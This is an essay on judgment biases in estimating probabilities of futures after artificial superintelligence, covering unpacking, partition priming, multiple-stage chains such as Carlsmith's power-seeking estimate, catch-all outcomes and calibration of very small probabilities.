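The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied missing entries in *Fault Trees* (1978). A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. Theirs sorted the reasons a car might not start into seven branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". People estimated how many failures out of 100 belonged in each branch. Some saw the whole tree, while others saw a version with three branches removed.

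Anyone who allowed for the missing failures would have counted them under "all other problems". The last column shows how large that heading should then have been, based on the answers of people who saw the full tree.

| Version of the tree | Given to "all other problems" | Needed to cover what was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Full tree | 8% | 8% |
| Without starting system, ignition and vandalism | 14% | 47% |
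| Without battery, fuel system and other engine problems | 23% | 61% |

People assigned most of the failures from the missing branches to the remaining ones. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26% to 43%. Experienced mechanics did better, but even they increased "all other problems" by only about half as much as they should have.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein also found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two branches. Adding more detail to the tree had only small effects. So the number of entries seems to matter more than how detailed each one is.

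Someone who takes their list of outcomes from a single book about AI takeover is like the people who saw the shortened tree. They will hardly notice which futures the book left out, and they will assign the probability of those futures to the ones it describes.

### Unpacking

Unpacking means splitting one outcome into named parts. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a theory of its effects in *Support Theory* (1994). They propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, rather than to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, *s*, which is how strong the evidence for it seems. When a person compares description A with its alternative B, the judged probability of A is

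*s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

The theory assumes that a description usually gains support when its parts are named. "Cancer, heart disease or another natural cause" has more support than "a natural cause", although both cover the same deaths. Naming the parts of A therefore raises A's judged probability, and naming the parts of the alternative, B, lowers it.

In one experiment, people estimated the probability that a death in the United States had a particular cause. They gave heart disease 22%, cancer 18% and other natural causes 33%, for a total of 73%. Another group, asked about natural causes as a single category, said 58%.

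People can assign too much total probability to a set of outcomes even when the mention of an outcome gives no hint that it is likely. Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking people to take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. The average answers for the different digits added up to more than 100%, although a telephone number gives no hint about family size.

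Doctors make the same mistake when diagnosing patients. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital physicians. Half of them divided 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50% on average. The others had a list that also named appendicitis and two infections. They gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%, though together these covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the shorter list. The longer list lowered the estimate for gastroenteritis from 31% to 16%.

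In a second experiment, 52 expert physicians each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes for a man who had just had a heart attack. The averages were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for dying later within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years. These add up to 164%, and each was higher than the frequency in the medical literature. When Redelmeier and colleagues asked students about only two outcomes, surviving the hospital stay or dying during it, the averages added up to 99%. People apparently underrate alternatives that nobody has spelled out, rather than overrating whatever they are asked about, and with only two outcomes the alternative is obvious.

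The wording also affected decisions. Students read about a woman with a fever and a headache, and 20% of them would have ordered a brain scan when the text mentioned only sinusitis as a possible cause, compared with 32% when it also named four more serious conditions.

In six studies, Redden and Frederick (*Unpacking Unpacking*, 2011) found that unpacking an event can often make it seem less likely, particularly when the details were easy to think of anyway. The longer description is harder to take in, and people treat that difficulty as a sign that the event is improbable. The effect on a familiar outcome such as nuclear war is therefore hard to predict. Unpacking seems more likely to raise the estimate for an outcome that could come about in ways most people have never considered.

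### The pull towards equal shares

A list can distort probabilities even when every entry is clear. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen argue in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005) that people start by giving every entry the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. So the principle of indifference, which gave such different answers for extinction, influences even people who don't know of it.

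The first two of Fox and Clemen's five studies showed the pull toward equal probabilities both for separate events and for quantities divided into ranges. The next two showed that it weakens as people know more about the subject, and the last found it even among leading experts in decision analysis, who help clients estimate probabilities for a living. Fox and Clemen conclude that reminders, hints and unclear categories can't fully explain the results.

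The wording of a question can suggest a list of possibilities. In a 2003 paper, Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich asked some people how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week, which suggests two possibilities. They asked others how likely it was that the hottest day would be Sunday, which suggests seven. Of the people who got the second kind of wording, 49% gave exactly an equal share, such as one in seven, compared with 19% of those who got the first kind. The effect also appeared when people had some information. After reading part of a job applicant's letter of recommendation, people gave the applicant a median chance of 40% with one wording and 23% with the other.

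Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of these experiments with 603 Americans. Most of the results replicated, including the one about the job applicant, but the effects were weaker. One of the questions about things people knew nothing about and an experiment on choosing between gambles did not consistently support the original findings.

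A simple model shows what the pull could do to an unlikely outcome. Suppose a stated probability is a mixture of the person's belief and an equal share:

stated probability = λ × belief + (1 − λ) × *k*/*n*

Here *n* is the number of entries on the list, *k* is the number of those entries that the outcome takes up, and λ (lambda) is the weight on the person's actual belief. The table assumes a person who believes extinction has a probability of 1% and whose λ is 0.8.

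| List | Stated probability of extinction |
|---|---|
| 5 entries, one of them extinction | 0.8% + 4% = 4.8% |
| 8 entries, four of them causes of extinction | 0.8% + 10% = 10.8% |
| 50 entries, one of them extinction | 0.8% + 0.4% = 1.2% |

If the belief were one in a thousand, the first list would still give about 4.1%, nearly all of it because of the list's length. The value of 0.8 is only an illustration, and many people do write "0.01%" beside an entry. But someone who gives 4% to a future they find absurd, on a list of five, should suspect that they started from 20% and adjusted too little.

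### Correcting the numbers

The same model offers one way to undo the pull. If a person judges each event separately, the list has only two entries, "it happens" and "it doesn't", so every answer moves towards 50%. The sum of the answers for three parts will then exceed the answer for the whole by 1 − λ. In the experiment on causes of death, the excess was 73% − 58% = 15%, so λ was 0.85 and each answer contained 0.15 × 50% = 7.5 percentage points of pull. Subtracting 7.5 points and dividing by 0.85 gives

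| Cause of death | Stated | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 22% | 17% |
| Cancer | 18% | 12% |
| Other natural causes | 33% | 30% |
| All natural causes, judged as one | 58% | 59% |

The parts now add up to the whole. But the method makes any stated probability below 7.5% negative, so it fails for unlikely outcomes, where the correction matters most in a list of outcomes after ASI. The model is too crude for these outcomes because people's answers cannot all contain a fixed 7.5 points of pull.

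Redelmeier and colleagues know of no simple method for eliminating the effect, but advise doctors to unpack broad categories and compare equally specific possibilities. Someone with a list of outcomes can do this by assigning probabilities twice. They first estimate the probability of extinction and divide that figure among its causes. On another day, they estimate the probability of extinction from each cause separately and add the results.

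Suppose someone gives extinction a 5% probability when estimating it as a whole, but gives four causes of it 2%, 3%, 2% and 2% when estimating them separately, for a total of 9%. If they hadn't thought of one of the causes before, the 5% was probably too low. If they already knew of all four, the extra 4 points may have come from splitting extinction into four entries. They can check by dividing survival just as finely, into futures such as people governing ASI well, one country controlling it, or ASI turning out less powerful than expected. Once every entry has a probability, the total will probably be well over 100%, and scaling all the entries down to total 100% will remove some of the excess from extinction.

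The experiments mostly show only that two groups disagree, not which group's number is right. Nobody in the fault-tree study compared the answers with repair records, so the full tree may have made some problems seem too common. A longer list may not always give better estimates, and a person's first estimate may also be biased.

### Fifteen reasons for an okay outcome

Eliezer Yudkowsky made fun of unpacking in a prediction market on Manifold, a site where people bet play money. In *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, people bet on what the reason will be. An outcome is "okay" if existing humans don't die or suffer another awful fate and the future has at least 20% of the value it could have had. Yudkowsky wrote fifteen possible reasons, labelled A to O, and added an option for anything unlisted.

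Another option describes an argument that breaks okay outcomes into many categories, after which "Reality is very impressed with how disjunctive this sounds and allocates more probability". (A disjunctive claim can come true in several ways.) Yudkowsky, who expects AI to go badly, explains in a note that he can invent fifteen stories with happy endings, but this doesn't make a happy ending more likely. Readers get fifteen chances to overrate a story, and the options are too short to list what is wrong with each story.

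In a copy of the market from July 2025 or later, the leading option, at 17%, was that something simple works, such as training an AI on human writing and then rewarding it for being kind. Another 13% went to AI systems solving the alignment problem for their makers. The joke option stood at 3%, above the 2% for a future in which civilisation collapses and a wiser one takes its place. Traders probably didn't think the joke option was more likely. But a trader betting against it would have had to tie up 97 units of play money, perhaps for many years, to win 3, so prices of a few per cent in such a market carry little information.

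All these figures are conditional on an okay outcome, so they don't measure the chance of one. Even so, a reader who reads fifteen hopeful stories before estimating that chance will probably give a higher figure than one who doesn't. A market with fifteen reasons for a terrible outcome would presumably lower readers' estimates, and Yudkowsky concedes in his note that the bad endings are not set out.

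### Multiplying required steps

The note also describes the opposite error, which Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Anyone can make an outcome look very unlikely by splitting it into a long list of things that supposedly must all happen, assigning each a moderate probability, and multiplying the probabilities.

A well-known example is Nate Silver's 2015 forecast, which listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination for president. At 50% per stage, the chance of surviving all six is about 1.6%. Silver put it at around 2%, and Trump went on to win the nomination.

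If every stage is necessary, the probability of the outcome is the product of the probabilities of the stages, each conditional on the earlier ones having happened, but people go wrong in assigning those conditional probabilities. A candidate who has survived three stages is probably stronger than anyone thought, so the fourth stage should get more than 50%. People also hesitate to write 95% or 99% even where it is justified. Ten steps at 95% each give 60%, whereas ten at 85% give only 20%. There may also be routes to the outcome that skip some of the steps.

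*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, published by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in 2021, contains the best-known estimate of this form for AI, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It estimates the probability that AI systems would take power from humanity by 2070. The estimate has six steps, and the probability of each assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The last column adds ten percentage points to the probability of every step, up to a maximum of 100%.

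| Step | Carlsmith, 2021 | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|
| Building highly capable AI that plans and understands its situation becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 75% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to use | 40% | 50% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | 75% |
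| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 50% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| All six | 5% | 13% |

An extra ten points is well within the uncertainty of any of these steps, but together these increases multiply the result by about two and a half. The two steps at 40% contribute most, because raising 40% to 50% multiplies the result by 1.25, while raising 95% to 100% multiplies it by only 1.05.

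Carlsmith's first step is about timing. Leaving it out gives 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 8%, which is closer to the probability we need for outcomes after ASI. It is still not conditional on ASI, because the AI in the first step could fall well short of outperforming people at nearly everything.

In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Nate Soares, then the director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had reviewed the report and thought its structure pushed the estimate down, because disaster can happen in many ways while survival requires a long series of things to go right. His own estimate was above 75%.

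Carlsmith himself warned that splitting a claim into many steps can bias the result downwards. His chain is still useful because its conditions are explicit and a reader who disagrees can say which of the six numbers is wrong. But the 5% covers only catastrophe by the route he described. It does not include, for example, a dictator who uses obedient AI to rule for ever, so anyone who quotes it as the total risk from AI misreads it.

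People who expect a good outcome and people who expect a bad one both use this structure, in which several things must all be true. In the discussion under *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low* (Colbourn, 2023), Joshua Blake writes that most arguments for doom need quite a few hypotheses to be true, which makes them unlikely from the start. David Johnston instead builds a chain for an acceptable future. He gives 99% to people investing at least a common-sense amount in keeping AI controllable, 65% to that being enough, and 70% to human politics also going well, which multiplies to 45%. Someone who looked only at the structure could therefore conclude that either doom or safety is improbable, depending on whose argument they read.

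### Estimating from both directions

A chain is much less likely to mislead someone who also builds a chain for the opposite result. The two totals should add up to 100%. If they add up to less, some futures are on neither chain, or the probabilities given to some steps are too low.

Suppose someone accepts Carlsmith's last five steps, which give 8%, and Johnston's three, which give 45%. That leaves 47% unaccounted for. Johnston describes part of it, the worlds where control is harder than expected but people invest more and succeed anyway. He thinks these are somewhat less likely than his main chain. The person might give them 25% and give 12% to disasters that people cause with AI that obeys them. To account for the remaining 10%, they would need to find another route or assign a higher probability to some step in one of the chains.

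Another check is to estimate the outcome's probability directly before building a chain of steps, then compare the two results. Someone might feel that an AI dictatorship has a 12% chance and then get 3% by multiplying steps. They should first look for the step that explains the difference. If they gave a step 30% and can't say why 70% would be wrong, the chain's result was too low. If they find a necessary step that they forgot when making the direct estimate, that estimate was too high.

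When there is no clear reason to drop either estimate, a compromise is reasonable. The forecasting group Samotsvety often pools its members' judgements by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which for two estimates means multiplying the odds together and taking the square root. Estimates of 12% and 3%, or odds of 12:88 and 3:97, give pooled odds of about 0.065, which is a probability of about 6%. The ordinary average would be 7.5%. The two methods differ more when one estimate is far smaller than the other.

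### Outcomes nobody has thought of

So far we have assumed that whoever wrote each list knew what to put on it. *How Many Alternatives?* (2009), by the psychologist Michael Smithson, points out that in many practical problems the list of possible outcomes is incomplete or open to dispute. The usual fix is to add a catch-all entry for "none of the above".

The philosopher Abner Shimony proposed in 1970 that scientists should treat the catch-all, the possibility that the truth is something nobody has formulated yet, as a hypothesis alongside their named theories. When somebody later proposes a serious new theory, its starting credence comes out of the catch-all. The named theories can keep their credences, because those added up to less than 100%.

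However, the catch-all is hard to update, because Bayes' rule requires knowing how probable the evidence would be if the catch-all were true. The philosopher Wesley Salmon thought estimating that probability was hopeless, since it would mean predicting the future course of science. He preferred to compare only the named theories with one another.

Salmon's approach makes it possible to compare two named outcomes without knowing what the catch-all contains, but it doesn't give the probability of either one. Suppose someone gives outcome A 50%, outcome B 30% and the catch-all 20%, and then receives evidence that is twice as probable under A as under B. The odds of A against B go from 5:3 to 10:3 whatever the catch-all contains. But the new probability of A depends on how probable the evidence is under the catch-all. If it is as probable as under A, then A ends up at 59%. If it is only a quarter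 as probable as under A, then A ends up at 71%.

Kyle Stanford gives a historical reason for making the catch-all large. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), he argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that later scientists accepted, even though these fitted the evidence of the time as well as the theories they believed. Darwin, for example, thought that the parts of a parent's body send particles to the offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parents and offspring might resemble each other because they have inherited the same material. If able people overlooked such alternatives for centuries, people today are probably overlooking some too.

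Critics of Stanford reply that science now has far more people looking for alternatives and better ways to find them. That reply is weaker for outcomes after ASI, which relatively few people have studied for a few decades. But Stanford's argument is about theories, and a list of outcomes, unlike a list of theories, can avoid the problem. For instance, the table that sorts futures by who holds control and who is alive has a place for every future, including those nobody has imagined, so it needs no catch-all at the top level. When someone divides an entry into stories, though, that entry needs its own "some other way" to cover the unimagined futures within it.

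Moving the catch-all in this way makes the list complete, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty. If there are ways to go extinct that no one has thought of, the probability of extinction should be higher than the combined probability of the known ways. The same is true of every other outcome on the list.

### How much to give the catch-all

The probability that the next observation belongs to an unseen kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. I. J. Good published this formula in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. If a naturalist catches 50 butterflies and six species have turned up only once, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 6/50, or 12%. The estimate rests on the idea that a collection with many species seen only once has probably missed others that are equally rare.

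The Good–Turing estimate needs repeated observations from a source that stays much the same. No ASI has arrived, so there are no observations and the estimate is undefined. A person could apply the formula to suggestions instead. If 60 people each propose an outcome and 15 outcomes come up only once, the next suggestion has about a 25% chance of being new. But this measures how inventive people are, and the new outcome may be far less probable than those already listed. People who have read the same few books will also suggest few new outcomes, which makes the list look more complete than it is.

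Some forecasters put a number on the outcomes missing from their list. In October 2024, members of Samotsvety estimated the probability that various calamities would directly kill more than a million people in at least one of the next ten years. Their list ran from war to alien invasion and included "the unexpected" for anything not on it. Four forecasters gave that entry 30%, 20%, 20% and 15%, for a pooled figure of 21%. Only war (23%) and natural pandemics (22%) were rated more likely, while AI got 10%. One forecaster found it funny that the entry came out so high after they had tried to list everything that could plausibly go wrong.

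These figures aren't conditional on ASI, and the events overlap, so the 21% isn't one share of a total of 100%. Its threshold is also a million deaths, which is much lower than the bar for most outcomes after ASI. Still, experienced forecasters gave a catch-all a higher probability than most of the named entries. Traders in Yudkowsky's market gave their catch-all only 8%, although the fifteen stories listed with it were all guesses at one answer.

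One of the Samotsvety forecasters suggested finding a base rate by asking which past catastrophes would have surprised people beforehand. Someone could do the same with old lists of AI futures. For example, none of Max Tegmark's twelve scenarios from 2017 has an ASI leaving Earth, but Bussmann's later list includes that outcome. Counting such omissions shows that earlier lists had gaps, but not how probable the missing outcomes were.

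The experiments on unpacking suggest that a person's first figure for the catch-all will usually be too low. Brenner and Koehler (1999) found that alternatives seem to have less support when they are combined into one residual entry. In the fault-tree study, people gave "all other problems" less than a third of the probability it should have had when starting system, ignition and vandalism were left off the list. The proper size of a catch-all depends on what the list already covers, so tripling every one would be a mistake. For a list of stories, 5% looks hard to justify, and 10% to 30% seems a more sensible starting point. If the list is built from questions with complete sets of answers, the forecaster can spread that amount among its entries.

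### When someone thinks of a new outcome

Sooner or later a person hears of an outcome that was not on their list. Bayes' rule doesn't cover this case, because it only revises credences in outcomes the person already had in mind.

In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule they call reverse Bayesianism. When someone learns of a new outcome, they reduce their credence in every old outcome by the same proportion, so the ratios among the old outcomes stay the same. Suppose someone gave 10% to extinction, 30% to an AI system that runs society, and 60% to people using ASI as a tool. They then hear for the first time that an ASI might leave Earth, and give this 5%. Each old figure shrinks by a twentieth, to 9.5%, 28.5% and 57%.

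If the list had included a catch-all of at least 5%, the new outcome's probability could have come from it, as Shimony suggested, and the named entries would have kept theirs. If the old entries already covered every possibility, one of them included ASI leaving. On the list divided by whether humans could overrule any AI system acting on Earth, that outcome belongs in the 60% entry, which splits into 55% for ASI as a tool and 5% for ASI that leaves, while extinction stays at 10%.

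Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue that keeping the old ratios is not always reasonable, because a new possibility can change what the old evidence means. In their example, a person whose partner claimed to be working late sees the partner enter a close friend's house and concludes that the two are having an affair. Someone else then suggests that they might be planning a surprise birthday party. Adding this possibility to the list makes an affair less likely compared with an ordinary friendship, because the visit no longer points so strongly to an affair.

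The outcome in which the ASI departs can have the same effect. Suppose the person gave extinction 10% mainly because they thought an ASI would want the Earth's matter and energy. Hearing about this outcome may make them notice that space has far more of both. They might then cut extinction to 6% while leaving AI rule at 30%, which changes the odds between the two from 1:3 to 1:5. Another person might raise extinction instead, reasoning that an ASI with plans for space would first strip the Earth for materials.

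## Giving probabilities far below one per cent

People who list a far-fetched outcome often give it a probability of one in a million when they mean little more than "almost certainly not", which is a much weaker claim. Moving from a credence of 1% (odds of 1:99) to one in a million (odds of 1:999,999) takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10,000 to 1 against the outcome.

Evidence this strong is common in everyday life. If a neighbour says that the code for the front door is 4071, that one sentence raises the probability of that code from 1 in 10,000 to near certainty. But nobody can look up what an ASI will do. The evidence consists mostly of arguments, comparisons with other technologies and tests of less capable AI systems, and each of these usually favours one answer over another by a modest factor. Getting from 1% to one in a million would take fourteen independent pieces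 of evidence, each twice as probable if the outcome is false as if it is true.

### A million statements

Yudkowsky describes a test for this level of confidence in *Infinite Certainty*. Someone who is 99.9999% sure of a claim should be able to make a million "equally fraught" statements and be wrong about once. At one statement every ten seconds, eight hours a day, this would take nearly a year. So someone who gives a one-in-a-million probability to an ASI leaving Earth should imagine spending a year making equally difficult predictions about future technology, and expect only one to be wrong.

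The single error is an average. A perfectly calibrated person who made a million independent statements at this level would have a 37% chance of making no errors and a 26% chance of making two or more. The number also measures confidence that a whole statement is true, not how much of it is true. As Yudkowsky points out, being 99% confident that 2 + 2 = 4 doesn't mean thinking it holds 99 times out of 100. Likewise, giving extinction a probability of one in a million doesn't mean expecting an ASI to kill one person in a million.

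Yudkowsky doubted that people could be right even 99.99% of the time about claims like "53 is a prime number" if they had to make 10,000 independent statements of that sort and check each in a new way. Peter de Blanc (2008), in a post also called *Infinite Certainty*, described an online chat in which someone was completely sure that 7 is prime and agreed to pay $100 if it wasn't. They took the same bet on 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23, refused it on 27, and kept accepting primes and refusing other numbers until they accepted 51, which is 3 × 17.

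The anecdote is weaker evidence than it looks. The person was right about 7, and lost the money by treating 51 as equally obvious without checking it. Anyone can check 53 in a few seconds. If it were the product of two smaller numbers, one of them would be below 8, since 8 × 8 is 64, so 53 would be divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, and it isn't. Someone who has done this can be much surer about 53 than a tired person glancing at 51. The anecdote does show how easily people extend their confidence from a well-founded statement to one that only looks similar.

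The probability given to a claim about ASI depends most on which similar statements it is compared with. Some confident denials that a technology would arrive have been famously wrong. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that "man would not fly for fifty years", and two years later they flew. People remember such failures and forget the thousands of inventions that did come to nothing, so these examples can't show how often denials are wrong. But they make it hard to believe that the error rate is anywhere near as low as one in a million.

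### Specific scenarios and ruled-out scenarios

Some one-in-a-million claims pass the test easily. If exactly one of a lottery's million tickets will win, a person can say of each ticket that it will lose and be wrong exactly once. This takes no skill at forecasting, because the small probability comes from the number of tickets. The person only has to trust that the draw is fair.

Outcomes after ASI can be improbable for the same reason. Suppose someone gives a 5% chance to an ASI leaving Earth during its first ten years. If no day is more likely than another, the chance that it leaves on a particular day is about 1 in 73,000, and in a particular hour about 1 in 1.75 million. This person can be very confident that the ASI won't leave between three and four o'clock on a given afternoon, even though they think it might leave at some point in the decade.

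A person who gives one in a million to the ASI leaving at any time in those ten years is making a different sort of claim. They can't point to a million similar alternatives, because the outcome is about as broad as the others on the list. They need an argument that rules it out, and they have to be almost certain that the argument is right. (The chance of a mistake in the argument is often far larger than one in a million.)

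A person can check whether a probability is tiny only because the scenario is detailed by removing details until it is as broad as the other outcomes on the list. If the probability rises to several per cent, the details were making it small. If it stays at one in a million, the person needs an argument to justify it. This test settles most disputes over whether a tiny probability is overconfident. It also explains why someone can reasonably give tiny probabilities to each of a thousand detailed science-fiction plots, but would be very rash to give the same probability to "some AI system takes control".

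Estimating a probability by counting alternatives is unreliable when some alternatives are more likely than others. For example, the chance that the head of a leading AI company ends up ruling the world is higher than one in eight billion, because that person starts much closer to power than almost everyone else.

Many scenarios seem unlikely partly because they are specific and partly because a theory rules them out. One example is a future in which an AGI adopts a major religion. Religious goals may be a minute fraction of the goals an AI could have, but that makes the scenario as unlikely as a winning lottery ticket only if every goal is equally likely. Developers train AI systems on human writing, much of it religious, so human goals could be far more likely than their share of all conceivable goals. A tiny probability for this scenario therefore depends on a theory of how AI systems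 acquire goals, and anyone who assigns that probability needs to be correspondingly sure of the theory.

### How often extremely confident people are wrong

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, who ran the fault-tree study, published experiments on extreme confidence in 1977. People answered general-knowledge questions with two possible answers and stated the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of a million to one, they were wrong about 5% of the time, which is 50,000 times as often as those odds implied. The table compares this with results for less extreme confidence in similar experiments.

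| Stated odds of being right | Answers that were right | Odds those answers deserved |
|---|---|---|
| 99:1 | About 80% | 4:1 |
| 100,000:1 | About 85% | 6:1 |
| 1,000,000:1 | About 95% | 19:1 |

Answers given with higher stated odds were more often correct. But from the top row to the bottom, the stated odds rose by a factor of about 10,000, while the odds warranted by the answers' accuracy rose less than fivefold. A feeling of extreme certainty is therefore evidence that an answer is right, but much weaker evidence than the stated odds suggest.

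Psychologists and philosophers have since argued over what such experiments prove. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and less so, or even underconfident, on easy ones, so the choice of questions can make the effect grow, vanish or reverse. The experiments also offered only two answers per question. They did not test predictions such as that a single lottery ticket will lose, which people would get right nearly every time. The results therefore don't justify multiplying every small probability by 50,000. They apply best to claims that rest on a person's knowledge or reasoning, such as the claim that some broad outcome of ASI is out of the question.

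When people are nearly certain of opposite answers, we have further evidence of overconfidence, even if nobody knows which answer is right. In a survey of about 1,400 readers of the forum LessWrong, around 80 were at least 99.9% sure that there are intelligent aliens elsewhere in our galaxy, and around 170 were at least 99.9% sure that there are none. One group must be wrong, so around 80 or more of these 250 people were mistaken. If they were all well calibrated, we would expect about 0.25 errors. The readers knew more about probability than most people, and many had probably read warnings against this mistake.

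### 5% or 1 in 15 million

The format of a question can change people's answers more than any argument about ASI is likely to. The Forecasting Research Institute found this in a public survey alongside its 2022 tournament on existential risk, which Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. According to Bridget Williams's summary for the institute, the survey's 912 respondents were college graduates, largely from the UK and the US. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%.

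The institute then asked people from the same sample a different question. It showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). It asked them to fill in X in a "1-in-X" chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 1 in 15 million. The table also includes the medians from the tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* summarises.

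| Group and format | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, percentages | 1% | 0.38% |
| Experts, percentages | 6% | 3% |
| Public, percentages | 5% | 2% |
| Public, "1 in X" with examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The public's first answers fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts, but their later answer for extinction was lower by a factor of 750,000. If either answer were a settled belief, the people who gave it should have had trouble accepting the other.

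The institute changed both the format and the examples, so the results don't show which change mattered. One reader of the announcement suggested that people mostly see percentages between 5% and 95%, as in election forecasts, and see "one in a million" when someone means that something hardly ever happens. Another reader suspected that the examples made the difference and proposed a test. One group would see rare events written as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and another would see ordinary events, such as a die landing on 5, written as "1 in X". If only the examples matter, only the first group should give the low answers.

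There is some evidence that the choice of examples affects the probabilities people give. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes a follow-up in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). When the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest probability that remained. Karger could not tell whether these people were badly calibrated or were trying to say that they thought the risk was very low.

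The typical respondent probably believed neither 5% nor 1 in 15 million. The lower figure is hard to defend as a considered probability because it covers extinction from every cause, and few people would keep it after comparing it with the risk from asteroids alone. The astronomer Clark Chapman once estimated a one-in-a-million chance that an asteroid big enough to wipe out humanity will take us by surprise in the next century, which is roughly 1 in 1.3 million over the period to 2100. For the total risk of extinction to be 1 in 15 million, more than nine in ten such impacts would have to leave survivors, and wars, pandemics and AI would have to add nothing.

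The 5% does not fail such a simple check, but it could still be inaccurate. Morris and the institute (2023) write in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people mostly treat very unlikely events as impossible, but give such an event too much weight when asked to think about it. Asking for a percentage may have led respondents to overestimate the probability of extinction here. Many may have had no opinion about whether it was closer to one in a hundred or one in a million, and made up a number that sounded small in whichever format they were using.

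The ratio between the median estimates for extinction caused by AI and for all extinction hardly changed between formats. It was 40% in the percentage format and 50% in the "1 in X" format. Because these ratios compare group medians, they may not match any one person's view. Still, they suggest that people can say how likely one disaster is compared with another even when they have almost no idea how likely either is.

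### Would experts change their answers as much?

As of September 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute had not tried the new format on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity under the institute's announcement, expected the effect to be smaller for both groups, because most of the experts already had views about these risks and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. The reader who had raised the issue agreed, but replied that a nearly millionfold effect could shrink a great deal and still be enormous. If the superforecasters' estimates fell by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by a factor of 10,000, their median probabilities of extinction would become 1 in 100,000 and about 1 in 170,000, respectively.

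The tournament forecasts suggest that the shift would be much smaller than this. The median superforecaster gave 0.001% to extinction from nuclear war by 2030 and 0.074% by 2100, while the AI experts gave 0.02% to extinction caused by AI by 2030 and 3% by 2100. Forecasters were evidently able to use probabilities below 1%. Those probabilities may still be inaccurate, and only an experiment could show how much of the experts' 3% comes from the format. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, but both groups could still be sensitive to wording about extinction.

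Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasters need answer formats that let them reliably express differences between very small probabilities. They also wanted forecasters to practise on probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds, where the researchers know the right answer. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that, in an experiment led by Atanasov, some ways of asking about improbable events were producing more accurate answers than others. The experiment had a few hundred participants at that point, and Karger did not know whether the result would hold.

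### Placing an outcome on a ladder

Until better evidence arrives, a person can estimate a small probability by comparing the outcome with events whose probabilities they know. Karger tried this with the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, by asking for the chance that someone in the United States dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed less than one in a million, then heard that the figure for lightning is about 1 in 300,000. Rodriguez reasoned that fatal allergies to stings are probably more common than fatal lightning strikes and raised the guess to 1 in 70,000. Karger said the answer was around 1 in 50,000.

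It is a single example, and Karger stressed that nobody knew whether such comparisons help on average. The answer also depends on the time period. A lifetime risk of 1 in 50,000 over about 80 years is roughly 1 in 4 million per year, so Rodriguez's first guess would have been right for a single year. Comparisons only work if both risks cover the same length of time, so a probability for the ten years after ASI should be converted before it is compared with an annual risk.

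The table gives a ladder of this kind. Runs of heads with a fair coin are useful because they aren't tied to a period of time, and anyone can work out their probability and add as many rungs as they like.

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| Dying in a car accident, over a lifetime | About 1 in 100 |
| Ten heads in a row | 1 in 1,024 |
| Dying from a bee or wasp sting, over a lifetime | About 1 in 50,000 |
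| Dying from lightning, over a lifetime | About 1 in 300,000 |
| Twenty heads in a row | About 1 in a million |
| A random newborn becoming US president | About 1 in 10 million |
| Thirty heads in a row | About 1 in a billion |

People drift towards the lowest event on the ladder, so it should extend well below any probability the person seriously expects to use. It should also start with ordinary events. In a comment on Morris's post, Stan Pinsent proposes first finding the order of magnitude (say, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000) and then narrowing it down. A person can do this once from the top of the ladder and once from the bottom. If they stop at 1 in 500 going down and at 1 in 200,000 coming up, their estimate is very uncertain, and they need some other way to choose between the two.

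The "1 in X" format shows differences between small probabilities more clearly than percentages do, but relying on it alone would be unwise given what happened in the public survey. Someone who writes "1 in 10 million" should convert it to 0.00001% and also ask what they would have answered if the question had only offered percentages. If they would have said "about 1%", their two answers differ by a factor of 100,000.

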